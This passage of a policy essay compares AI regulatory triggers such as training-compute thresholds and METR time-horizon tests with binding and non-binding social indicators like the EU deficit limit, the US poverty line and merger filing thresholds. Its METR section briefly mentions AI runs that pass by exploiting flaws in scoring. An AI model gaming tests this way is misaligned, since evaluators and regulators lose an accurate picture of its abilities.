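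The same reanalysis found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If METR's timings are all too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. Kwa regards the slope as the paper's most important result, ahead of any one model's horizon. The chart is therefore much better evidence that AI is improving fast than that a particular model's horizon has passed eight hours. Evidence of fast improvement is enough for someone arguing for a slowdown, but a regulator applying a threshold needs to know whether a particular model has crossed it.

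The uncertainty is also greatest for the most capable models, where a law would need precision. A threshold meant to catch the next generation of models has to sit at or above the level of the best current ones, where METR has few tasks. None of its 228 tasks takes more than 30 hours. If a model passes nearly all of them, the fit can barely distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200. Longer tasks are expensive because someone has to write each one and pay skilled people to spend days on it, and many of those people fail. Training compute has no such ceiling, since adding up 10²⁷ operations is no harder than adding up 10²⁵.

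Testing one model takes about a thousand runs. These could in principle be done in a day, but METR allows at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks and reviewers have to look for runs in which the AI passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Testing also can't start until the model exists. METR has limited capacity and does not promise to cover every release. In the spring of 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a task-horizon figure. A regulator could pay for more testing but would have to build an organisation to do it, whereas developers already estimate their compute.

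Even a perfect measurement would cover only certain kinds of work. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. A law would have to name the kind of task, and SB 53 addresses deaths and large-scale damage, which a programming horizon does not measure. Somebody would also have to choose a success rate. METR reports horizons at 50% and 80%, while Kwa notes that some tasks are worth handing over to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

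Critics also say the tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to contrived programming problems and a small, unrepresentative group of human testers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their internal work. Extended to September 2026, the trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The exact ratios are not very reliable because the 26.7-hour figure is reconstructed from the Epoch index and the kinds of work differ, but their direction agrees with METR's own research. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular automated test.

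In its November update, METR responds to this with the open-ended tasks that Newsroom America described. These tasks are closer to real work, but METR's staff have to judge the results because a program cannot. That trade-off is reasonable for a research institute but would be harder for a regulator to accept, because a developer could then dispute the examiners' opinions as well as the choice of tasks and the shape of the curve.

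## Social indicators that bind governments and social indicators that are only published

Lawmakers have used social statistics for longer than they have used AI metrics. The European Union's limit on government deficits and the American poverty line have shaped budgets and benefits for decades. Other indicators started with a law, a commission or a governor's support but changed almost nothing.

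One of the four features, having a number before deployment, needs adapting for this comparison because nobody deploys an economy the way a company deploys a model. The nearest equivalent is a number that officials know before they make the decision it is meant to guide.

### Where the 3% limit came from

The EU treaties set a reference value of 3% of GDP for a government's deficit, the amount by which its spending in a year exceeds its revenue. The figure began in French budget politics. Guy Abeille, a young finance ministry official in 1981, described its origin to the newspaper *Le Parisien*, in an interview translated in CounterPunch's *How Europe's Budget Straightjacket was Born* (2014). One night that May, the budget director, Pierre Bilger, called in Abeille and a colleague, Roland de Villepin. President Mitterrand had just taken office and wanted a simple rule that sounded like economics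 to use against ministers who asked him for money.

The two officials measured the deficit against GDP because everyone in economics refers to GDP. They rejected 1% as impossible to achieve and thought 2% would put the government under too much pressure. That left 3%, which reminded Abeille of the Trinity. He said the work took less than an hour and that nobody expected the rule to outlast the year.

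The story depends heavily on the inventors' own memories. ENSAE, the school where Abeille studied, gives the same year and ministry in *Economy Finance Breakfast with Guy Abeille*, but that page announces a talk by Abeille himself. *Why 60 and 3 Percent?*, by the economist Jan Priewe (2020), cites a German newspaper whose reporters had also spoken to the inventors. Priewe found no sound economic justification for the limit in the European authorities' later documents either.

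French negotiators took the 3% figure into the talks on the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which laid the basis for the euro, and the Germans accepted it. The negotiators paired it with a limit on total government debt of 60% of GDP, roughly the average of the 12 member states at the time. Hans Tietmeyer, one of the German negotiators, later recalled that they had seen a rough connection between the two numbers. If a country with a GDP of 100 and a debt of 60 borrows 3 in a year when its GDP grows by 5% before adjusting for inflation, its debt rises to 63, which is still 60% of its new GDP of 105.

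The connection does not hold at other growth rates. If GDP grows by 3% a year, a country can borrow only 1.8% of GDP a year and keep its debt at 60%. If it borrowed 3% every year, its debt would climb towards 100% of GDP, even though it never broke the deficit limit. A country also needs room to borrow more in a recession, so Priewe considers the two limits inconsistent with each other.

The 3% limit has a weaker justification than the compute thresholds, whose designers could at least point to a link between computation and capability. It has nevertheless been in force for more than 30 years, so a number evidently doesn't need a persuasive derivation to gain legal force.

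### Procedures without fines

The limit originally helped decide which countries could adopt the euro. Since the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, it has also applied to countries that have already joined. When a deficit exceeds 3%, the European Commission writes a report. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can then declare the deficit excessive and set a deadline for correcting it. If the Council finds that a government has taken no effective action, a country that uses the euro can face a fine.

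Ministers have been reluctant to take that last step against one another. In November 2003, the Commission proposed tightening the procedures against Germany and France, and the Council refused. Governments rewrote the pact in 2005 to allow more exceptions.

In July 2016, the Council of the European Union found that Portugal had taken no effective action to correct its deficit. The standard fine of 0.2% of GDP came to €358.7 million. In *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), the Council concluded that no exceptional economic circumstances justified a reduction, but it cancelled the entire fine at Portugal's request. Spain also escaped a fine and got two more years to bring its deficit below 3% of GDP, according to Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*.

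By November 2026, ten of the 27 member states were in the EU's excessive deficit procedure. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) reports that the Commission put eight cases on hold and asked the Council to act against Bulgaria and Hungary. Bulgaria had adopted the euro only that year. Its prime minister called the Commission's proposed fine unfair and said it was the first under the EU's revised rules, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC's proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). The EU had not yet fined any member state or suspended its EU funds under the procedure, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026).

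Between 1998 and 2021, governments kept to the four fiscal rules in the European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* in slightly more than half of cases. The rules cover the deficit, debt, spending and the deficit adjusted for the economic cycle. The tracker counts a country as keeping to the deficit rule if its deficit is at most 3% of GDP, or exceeds that by no more than half a percentage point for a single year.

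The limit still binds governments, because a breach creates legal duties and deadlines even if no fine follows. It also changes budgets. To have its fine cancelled, Portugal promised to keep spending worth 0.2% of GDP frozen and to improve its underlying budget balance in 2017 by a further 0.25% of GDP, although pressure from lenders might have led it to make some of these concessions anyway.

Officials have only forecasts of the deficit while a government is spending the money. The Commission plans to look again at the eight paused cases in spring 2027, when the actual figures for 2026 are available. The treaty reduces this problem by covering planned as well as actual deficits. Governments in the euro area also send their draft budgets to the Commission each autumn, so officials can object before the year starts.

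The Commission now relies partly on the growth of government spending after certain adjustments, which governments control more directly. Belgium's adjusted spending was projected to grow by 2.2% in 2026, below its ceiling of 2.5%, so the Commission did not escalate its case. Yet the Commission also expected Belgium's deficit to be the joint highest in the euro area by 2028, at 5.7% of GDP, if its policies did not change.

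### A food budget multiplied by three

The American poverty line began as a research tool. In 1963, Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, wanted to estimate how many children were growing up poor. The Department of Agriculture had priced several diets, and she took the cheapest, which the department intended for temporary or emergency use. A 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, so she multiplied the cost of the diet by three. She used different calculations for couples and people living alone. A family of four needed a little over $1,000 a year for food, so she counted it as poor if its income was below about $3,100.

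President Johnson declared a war on poverty in January 1964, and the new Office of Economic Opportunity needed a way to count the poor. It adopted Orshansky's figures as a working definition in 1965. In 1969, the Bureau of the Budget made a version of them the official federal statistic. Since then, the government has raised the poverty line with overall consumer prices instead of recalculating it from the cost of food.

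The official directive cautioned that the thresholds had not been developed for running particular programmes. Legislators and agencies used them that way anyway, through a simplified version called the poverty guidelines, which the Department of Health and Human Services updates every year. The 2025 guideline for a family of four in most of the country was $32,150. A household can generally get food stamps if its income before deductions is at most 130% of the guideline, or $41,795 for that family. In states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, most adults qualify with incomes up to 138% of the guideline.

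The poverty line has most of the features that the AI numbers share. Before deciding on a family's application, a caseworker can learn the family's income, check it against pay slips or tax records, and compare it with a single figure. Some applicants hide income, but an agency can investigate them.

The same features do not explain why this particular poverty measure has survived. Food now takes about an eighth of household spending, so Orshansky's method would give a multiplier closer to eight than to three. The official statistic also counts cash income before tax and ignores food stamps and tax credits, so a programme can make millions of families better off without lowering the official poverty rate.

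In 1995, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended replacing the official US poverty measure. Since 2011, the Census Bureau has published the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts many non-cash benefits, subtracts expenses such as taxes and medical costs, and adjusts for local housing costs. Like the official measure, it is a single measure from the Census Bureau, and most economists would consider it closer to what poverty means, but no major programme uses it to decide eligibility.

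The old line remains in use partly because a caseworker would need more information to apply the newer measure. Switching would also take benefits from some families, give them to others, and move federal money between states, so every programme that refers to the old line gives somebody a reason to keep it.

### Four attempts that changed little

In the 1960s, American social scientists tried to give social conditions the same standing in government as economic growth, a campaign that became known as the social indicators movement. One of its founding works, *Social Indicators* (1966), edited by Raymond Bauer, came out of a project for NASA on the space programme's effects on society. In 1967, Senator Walter Mondale proposed a Council of Social Advisers and an annual social report, modelled on the Council of Economic Advisers and the economic report that Congress had created in 1946.

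The Senate passed versions of Mondale's bill, but the House never did. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare produced a trial report, *Toward a Social Report*, in January 1969, in the last days of the Johnson administration. Between 1973 and 1980, federal statisticians published three large volumes of charts on subjects such as health, housing and crime. The volumes contained little interpretation, and no official had to respond to them. The Reagan administration cut the funding, and a fourth volume never appeared. The movement improved the country's surveys and statistics, but none of its indicators had legal consequences.

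Congress tried again in the 2010 health reform law, which created a Commission on Key National Indicators. Its eight members were to oversee a public website of indicators built with the National Academy of Sciences. The law authorised $70 million over nine years, but an authorisation only permits spending, and a separate act has to provide the money. Congressional leaders appointed commissioners, but Congress never funded the commission, so the website was not built.

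France went further, because its government did produce the required report. A law of April 2015, proposed by the Green member of parliament Eva Sas, required the government to report to parliament each year on new indicators of wealth, covering inequality, quality of life and sustainable development, and to assess how its main reforms affected them. The report was due in early October, when parliament starts work on the budget. The first edition had ten indicators, including the employment rate, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction and the country's carbon footprint. The government published several editions and then let the series lapse. The law did not require ministers to change a budget or a reform in response to the figures, and it set no penalty for failing to publish them.

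In 2010, under Governor Martin O'Malley, Maryland became the first American state to calculate a Genuine Progress Indicator, a single dollar figure that can be compared with GDP. The calculation starts with household spending and adjusts it for income inequality. It then adds a value for unpaid work such as housework and volunteering, and subtracts the costs of pollution, crime, commuting and lost farmland. State officials published the figure, but no tax, grant or permit in Maryland depended on it, and O'Malley, its main supporter, left office in 2015.

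In *Measuring Prosperity*, Christine Corlet Walker and Tim Jackson explain that such an index appeals to decision-makers because they are used to GDP and find a figure in money familiar, and that the public can easily follow it. Its weakness, they write, is that nobody buys or sells clean air or housework done at home, so researchers have to estimate their prices by methods that officials find hard to defend. Maryland's experience shows that reducing many things to one figure is not enough to make a number binding. But Maryland's indicator arrives after the year it describes and its prices are open to dispute, so its experience doesn't show that all four features together would be insufficient.

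The table compares these numbers on the four features. It leaves out the 2010 commission, which never produced any.

| Indicator | Known before the decision? | One figure? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to game? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU deficit limit | Forecast only; actual figure months later | Yes | Yes, EU statisticians | No, as Greece's false figures showed | Opens a procedure with deadlines |
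| US poverty guideline | Yes | Yes, for each family size | Yes, from income records | Partly | Decides eligibility for benefits |
| Supplemental Poverty Measure | Possible, with more data | Yes | Yes, with more records | Partly | None |
| US social indicator volumes | No | No, many charts | Yes | Untested | None |
| French wealth indicators | No | No, ten figures | Yes | Untested | An annual report |
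| Maryland's Genuine Progress Indicator | No | Yes | Method yes, prices disputed | Untested | None |

Three indicators are listed as "untested" under gaming because nobody has much reason to manipulate a number that nothing depends on. Resistance to gaming therefore can't explain why legislatures ignored them.

### What users told BRAINPOoL

Between 2011 and 2014, the EU funded a project called BRAINPOoL to find out why governments made so little use of alternatives to GDP. Its researchers interviewed the promoters of 17 indicator initiatives, held workshops with officials, and worked with seven organisations, including the OECD, the Welsh Government and the Czech town of Chrudim. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* sets out their findings.

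Some of the obstacles relate to the four features. GDP figures come out every three months, but the data for Germany's National Welfare Index were 18 months to two years old, and one Welsh indicator was several years out of date. Officials distrusted composite indexes because experts had to choose the weights, and they doubted surveys of how people feel because they found the answers hard to verify. Journalists preferred measures that reduced a complicated subject to one figure, such as the Human Development Index.

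The researchers nevertheless concluded that data were missing and budgets were small mostly because governments did not consider the subject important enough to pay for better numbers. Voters rarely asked for new indicators, and officials saw little democratic mandate for them. The alternatives also lacked a story as simple as the one that growth makes people better off. A Welsh official explained that growth was a priority because of the narrative around it. Several indicator producers doubted that a number could lead a government to adopt any policy it did not already favour. In France, some members of parliament called for a dashboard of sustainable development, unaware that one already existed.

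The project also found exceptions. Demand for an indicator often depended on a law or regulation that required officials to use it, for example in an evaluation. Indicators did better when they measured something policymakers believed they could influence, and when their producers met the users in person. Local projects had more effect than national ones.

These findings come mainly from interviews with people who were promoting or considering new indicators, conducted for a project that aimed to increase the use of such indicators. The interviewees had reason to blame politics more than their own methods. Their accounts are better evidence of why officials showed so little interest than of which obstacle mattered most.

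Governments have produced many more indicators since then. In the Club of Rome's *Indications of a better world?* (2025), the economist Katherine Trebeck, who has campaigned for alternatives to GDP since 2009, writes that over two-thirds of OECD governments now have frameworks for measuring wellbeing, but that these tend to go unused or appear in appendices to budget documents. Among the reasons she gives are that laws and administrative routines already refer to the existing metrics, that indicators give politicians nothing to announce or open, and that civil servants are too busy in a crisis to reconsider what they measure.

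New Zealand and Scotland have gone furthest. New Zealand regularly uses the indicators in its Living Standards Framework in budget decisions. But the political scientists Anders Hayden and Clay Dasilva found only incremental improvements in the two countries, according to Hot or Cool, a Berlin think tank. Wales gave its framework a stronger legal basis with a 2015 act that requires public bodies to set and pursue wellbeing objectives, but the act does not specify what must happen when a national indicator falls.

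Shorter lists have fared no better. In 2015, the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, proposed five headline indicators covering good jobs, wellbeing, carbon emissions, inequality and health. In 2018, another think tank, IPPR, proposed its own five. Hot or Cool attributes their limited impact to a lack of legitimacy, since experts chose both sets and neither had government backing. It still expects a short list to work if citizens choose it, but has no example of a government trying this.

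### Who wanted the number, and who paid

Another explanation is that a number becomes binding for political reasons, when it has a powerful sponsor, a narrow group bears the burden, and an agency is ready to act on it. On this view, the number's technical features matter less, and officials can improve them later.

The history of national income fits this account well, because officials' needs shaped the choice of measure more than its inventor's opinion did. Alessio Terzi (2021) explains in *Economic Policy-Making Beyond GDP* that researchers in several countries had made estimates before 1930, with little effect on policy. In the Great Depression, the US Congress realised it had no overall picture of the economy and asked for one, and the economist Simon Kuznets showed that Americans were earning half as much as before the crisis. During the Second World War, officials switched to measuring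 total production, which they needed for planning. Kuznets argued that governments should return to measuring income and its distribution after the war, but they did not.

Mitterrand backed the 3% deficit limit because he needed to refuse requests for money, and the French and German governments backed it later. The burden fell on a few governments, and finance ministries and the Commission were ready to apply the limit. Johnson's administration backed the official poverty line, and the Office of Economic Opportunity was the first to use it.

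But the burden of the poverty line is not narrow. Taxpayers in general pay for the benefits, and the families who lose most from the line are those just above it, who are numerous and poorly organised. A narrow burden also makes resistance easier. The economist Mancur Olson, who led the work on *Toward a Social Report*, had argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups in which each member has little to gain. By that argument, companies or governments will fight a number that burdens them, and the unpaid deficit fines are consistent with this. Both binding cases better fit a weaker condition, that no organised group was strong enough to block the number when governments adopted it.

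Political support is not enough either. Maryland's indicator had a governor behind it, the French law had a parliamentary majority, and Congress voted for the American commission. But no official in these cases had to make a decision that depended on the number. By contrast, Mitterrand had to answer ministers, and a welfare office has to accept or reject each application. These officials needed a number before they had a good one, and accepted a crude figure because it settled a recurring argument.

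This suggests that the four features matter most to an official who has to defend a decision about a particular person, company or government. A caseworker needs one income figure that she can check today, while a reader of a wellbeing report can use ten indicators that arrive late. The deficit limit shows that officials will accept a late, manipulable number if they want the decision badly enough, but they then have to add forecasts, audits and exceptions.

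The six indicators in the table are too few to settle the matter. They come from three places, and researchers picked them because what happened to them was already well known. Political explanations are also easy to fit afterwards, since almost any law that passed had a sponsor. A fairer test would require predicting what happens next.

### A handful of companies

The AI thresholds meet the political conditions at least as well as the technical ones. Senator Wiener in California and the sponsors in New York, Illinois and Congress wanted legislation on dangerous models and had to define which models their bills would cover. The European Commission set up its AI Office to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In California, developers report safety incidents to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services.

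The threshold also burdens unusually few companies. Few models exceed 10²⁶ operations, and a large developer can have several of them. Most voters and nearly all businesses therefore lose nothing directly from the threshold, so a legislator can support it without a local employer complaining. A limit on government borrowing, by contrast, can affect every school and hospital in the country.

These few companies are rich and well organised, as Olson would expect. They did not stop the thresholds from becoming law, but the vetoed California bill and the rewritten New York one show how much the duties shrank. Placing the burden on so few companies seems to have made the thresholds easier to pass but weakened the duties attached to them.

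The two explanations predict different things as computation gets cheaper. If legislators chose compute for its technical features, they will have almost the same reasons to use it when 200 models exceed the threshold, as analysts project for 2030. If they chose it because it affected only a few firms, many new companies will complain, and governments will face pressure to raise the threshold or add exemptions. The FRONTIER Act allows the threshold to be raised but never lowered, and the state laws include revenue tests. Both point towards the political explanation, but a careful legislator would also include these provisions to spare harmless small developers, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

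The 3% deficit rule is a closer precedent than compute for an indicator of human influence. AI companies can lobby against a fine, but they do not vote on it. The ministers who decide whether to punish an excessive deficit represent governments that may soon have one themselves, and they have cancelled or avoided every fine so far. An indicator of how far a state responds to its citizens would likewise measure governments and rely on them to act on the result.

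## Why lawmakers prefer numbers known before deployment

Officials who enforce the EU's deficit limit have to act on forecasts, because the actual figure arrives after the government has spent the money. Developers also forecast training compute, but they control the result and have good reason to get the forecast right. Heim and Koessler point out that a large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. Developers therefore calculate the number of operations in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data.

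### The life of a model

A developer budgets for a model, trains it, tests it and releases it, and then people use it. The table sorts the common measures by when each can be determined.

| Stage | Numbers first available | Duties that can still take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Estimated compute and cost | Notify a regulator, choose training data with care |
| Training | Actual compute and cost | Protect the model's weights from theft |
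| Testing | Benchmark scores, time horizon | Reduce risks, delay or cancel the release |
| Release | Terms of access, such as whether anyone can download the model | Publish a report, restrict access |
| Use | Users, incidents, harm | Report incidents, repair or withdraw the model |

A number can trigger duties only in its own row of the table or a later one. An estimate of compute can therefore trigger every duty in the table. Test scores come too late to change how the developer trained the model, and user numbers come too late to change the decision to release it.

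A developer could also try to forecast the later numbers. A model's prediction errors fall predictably as compute grows, so the developer can estimate them before training. Specific abilities are harder to predict, because they can seem to appear suddenly while the errors decline smoothly, as Heim and Koessler note. A company may know how many operations it will use to train its next model, and roughly how well the model will predict text, but not whether it will be able to break into a computer network.

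### What a regulator gains from knowing early

Bommasani and colleagues give two legal reasons why it matters when a metric's value becomes known. First, a company that learns early that a law covers it can prepare, such as by hiring safety staff or booking outside testers. Second, a legislature can't reasonably impose a duty on a stage of development that has already passed. For example, a developer that learned after release that it had to remove instructions for making pathogens from its training data would have to retrain the model to comply.

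The EU's AI Act takes advantage of early compute estimates by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks if its model has crossed the compute threshold or is going to cross it. Security also has to start early, because someone who copies a model's weights at the end of training has the model before anybody has tested it. Heim and Koessler argue that an early estimate lets developers put strong protection in place for the largest runs.

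Regulators also prefer compute because it takes less work to check than a model's abilities. If a law covered every model that scored above a certain mark on a test of hacking skill, every developer would have to run the test to find out whether the law applied. METR's time-horizon tests, for example, take at least a week or two per model. Checking an estimate of compute takes a few minutes of arithmetic, and nearly all developers can stop there. This is one reason Heim and Koessler want compute as a first filter, with more demanding tests only for the models it selects.

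The cost argument applies even to duties that begin late. California's SB 53 uses compute to decide which developers must publish transparency reports, but those reports are due at release, when developers already have test results. The need for a cheap number, rather than an early one, can therefore explain why the legislature used compute, although California had also copied its wording from Biden's order.

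Caputo (2025) adds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that scale made the industry easy to monitor because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Regulators could identify the few companies attempting such runs, predict roughly how capable the resulting models would be, and leave ordinary users alone.

### Who files and who gets investigated in merger law

American merger law has used a similar two-stage filter for almost 50 years. Before 1976, companies often completed mergers before the government had time to examine them. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, courts were often unwilling to undo a completed merger even when the government could show it was unlawful. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to report large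 deals to the two agencies for review and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them.

The size of the deal largely decides who must file. Companies are exempt in 2026 if the deal is worth less than $133.9 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026). For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, filing also depends on the companies' sales or assets, with thresholds of $26.8 million and $267.8 million, according to the law firm Akerman. The FTC adjusts all these figures every year for changes in gross national product. The compute thresholds have no such adjustment and stay fixed as computation gets cheaper.

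In the year to September 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions, and the agencies had the power to demand more information about 1,944 of them. They opened an initial investigation into 189 of these (9.7%) and issued a Second Request in 41 (2.1%). A Second Request is a demand for further documents and data, which is expensive to meet. It stops the deal until the companies have complied and the agency has had, in most cases, another 30 days to decide.

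The agencies' figures also show that a deal's size predicts their concern, but only crudely. Second Requests went to 4 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion, but to only 4 of the 542 worth less than $300 million. If Congress had set the threshold at $500 million, companies would have avoided 40% of the filings, but the agencies would have lost early notice of 9 of the 41 deals they examined most closely. An AI regulator would need several years of similar records to estimate what it would gain or lose by moving a compute threshold.

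No fixed number decides which deals receive a Second Request, but the agencies do have a numerical guide to which mergers are likely to harm competition. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures how far a few companies dominate a market. Its formula is

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is one company's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) uses the example of four companies with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600.

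A market with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 20% and 5% has an index of 2,350. If one of the 20% companies buys the 5% company, the new company has 25% and the index becomes 900 + 625 + 625 + 400 = 2,550, an increase of 200. The increase depends only on the shares of the merging companies. If these are a and b, it is always (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab, which here is 2 × 20 × 5 = 200.

Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that both agencies adopted in 2023, they presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The example meets both conditions. A merger of two companies with 5% each would add only 50 points and avoid the presumption. The presumption also applies if the merged company would have more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100. The companies can present evidence to rebut it,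 much as an AI developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

The values of 1,800 and 100 date from 1982. The agencies raised them in 2010, then restored the 1982 values in 2023 after deciding that they better reflected the risk to competition. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has since kept the 2023 guidelines, according to MLex's *US FTC Chairman Ferguson announces 2023 federal merger guidelines will remain*.

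Market concentration would make a poor first filter for mergers, because companies can argue for months about what belongs in the market. For example, a supermarket chain's share depends on whether discount stores and online grocers count. The price of a deal is easier to establish because it is in the contract.

The second stage is still easier in merger law than in AI. The agencies can calculate the index for a merger that has not happened, using the companies' current market shares. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the AI version of the second stage has to wait until there is at least a partly trained model to examine.

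Merger law also covers deals that the filter misses, because the ban on anticompetitive mergers applies to deals of every size, reported or not. Two of the 18 transactions that the agencies acted against in the 2025 fiscal year were unreported.

### What a factory could emit

The same timing problem arises in air pollution law, because a regulator cannot measure the smoke from a factory that has not been built. Large new plants need a permit before construction starts, so the permit rules rely on a plant's "potential to emit". Under the federal definition, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, this is the most pollution a plant could give off if it ran as hard as its design allows.

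The stricter permit programme applies to plants that could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Bommasani and colleagues give a threshold of 100 tons for certain categories, such as chemical plants. The EPA, the federal environmental agency, classes new plants that could not reach such thresholds as minor and regulates them under a separate programme.

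Suppose a new chemical plant would emit 40 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour at full power. If it ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, it would emit 350,400 pounds, or about 175 American tons (2,000 pounds each). This puts the plant above the 100-ton threshold, even if its owner intends to run it for only 4,000 hours, which would produce 80 tons. The owner can bring the plant's potential to emit under 100 tons by accepting a legal limit of fewer than 5,000 operating hours a year, provided that the federal government can enforce it.

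Potential to emit is a better early number than training compute in one respect, because it is an amount of the pollutant itself. It has a similar weakness, because it assumes a plant emits as much as it can, just as a compute threshold treats every large model as possibly dangerous. Plant owners can lower their number by accepting an enforceable limit, an option AI developers mostly lack. A developer that promised to release its model only to a few hospitals would still have used the same number of operations.

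Requiring a permit before construction also causes delay, and companies press for exceptions. *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026), a notice from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, describes a proposal to let owners build the non-emitting parts of a plant before they have a permit.

### The price of deciding early

A regulator who relies on a number known before deployment has little information, and will regulate some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. In 2024, Heim and Koessler compared three possible compute thresholds. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover only the next generation of models, whose abilities were hardest to foresee, but might miss dangerous models already in use. A threshold of 10²⁵ would also cover the leading models of the time. A threshold of 10²⁴ would leave a wide margin of safety but burden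 many developers whose models later proved harmless. No threshold removes both kinds of error, because models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

Compute thresholds can miss specialised models by a wide margin. AI tools that predict protein structures or do similar biological work generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. Biden's order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is the right measure for such tools. Data quality matters much more to what the tools can do, and so many laboratories can afford to train them that a low threshold would cover a large number of developers.

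A number known before deployment also doesn't show how a model will be used. A model's training compute is the same whether a company uses it to suggest recipes or to reject job applicants. Heim and Koessler agree that bias and discrimination call for rules about how organisations apply AI, whatever the size of the model. Most requirements in their full scheme would not depend on compute.

### Triggers that come later

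Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a number that fits the purpose of the rule. If legislators want to prevent cyberattacks, a test of whether a model can find weaknesses in software fits better than compute. If they fear large-scale disruption, they should look at how many people use a model and whether organisations rely on it for decisions such as hiring or benefits. Company size is a poor guide, because influential developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can be small, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

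Large developers already use capability triggers voluntarily. Their safety frameworks set levels of dangerous ability, and a model that reaches one is supposed to get stronger protection. Bommasani and colleagues think these frameworks could lead the industry to agree on which risks to measure and how, with outside auditors keeping standards equal.

They also acknowledge that it is unclear which risk tests deserve enough trust to carry legal consequences, though the pre-deployment testing by government institutes in the US and Britain may offer some guidance. A model has no users before it is deployed, and a developer that lets anyone download its model may never learn how many people run it. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler exclude capability tests and user numbers from the first stage, but would later combine each with compute to find the most capable and most widely used models.

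The objection that some numbers arrive too late is strong for duties that apply before or during training, but weak for other duties. A regulator can still ask a developer for incident reports on a model that reached ten million users yesterday. The order in which the regulator applies the numbers matters more, because if a compute threshold decides which models get tested, a small but dangerous model is never tested. A separate trigger based on tests or use could catch it, just as antitrust agencies can pursue a merger nobody reported. The AI Act provides something like this through the Commission's power to designate models, but the Commission first has to notice them.

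### Computation after training

The early count is becoming less informative because developers get more of a model's ability from computation that the count underweights or leaves out. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the problem with policy writers from Google DeepMind in October 2025. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Since then, developers have added reasoning training, a later stage in which a model learns to work through problems step by step.

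OpenAI's o1 illustrates the effect. Epoch AI believes OpenAI built it on an earlier model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 48% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and o1 answered 77% on its highest setting. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, but Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. Part of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered.

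Inference compute is the computation a model performs when it answers a request, and it increases when the model thinks for longer. A system that tries a hard problem 100 times and submits its best attempt uses about 100 times as much inference compute as it would for one attempt, while its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the thresholds in the AI Act and Biden's order attach no duty to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. Developers can also add abilities without more training by giving a model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code.

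Legislators could also count inference compute, but they would lose the advantages that made training compute attractive. Nobody knows the amount before deployment, because it depends on how people use the model. A large training run involves one customer and a few cloud companies, whereas inference is a constant stream of small requests, many of them sent by other programs, and monitoring them would intrude on users' privacy. The company that runs the model may also not be its developer. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference and found that 15 rely on technology that large providers already use commercially, but that none would be adequate against a government that ran the models itself and wanted to evade the rules.

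Ansari and Epoch AI both still see a role for training compute in choosing which models to examine more closely. Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models that take the most compute. Testing the selected models can make up for part of what the compute count misses, if testers give them the tools and thinking time that users will have. Heim and Koessler recommend testing enhanced versions for this reason, and suggest that regulators could also set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for later improvements. That margin would not cover Ansari's example, where training compute falls by a factor of 100. To cover it, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to 10²⁴, which Heim and Koessler considered very cautious in 2024 and which would bring in many more harmless models.

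## One number or a dashboard

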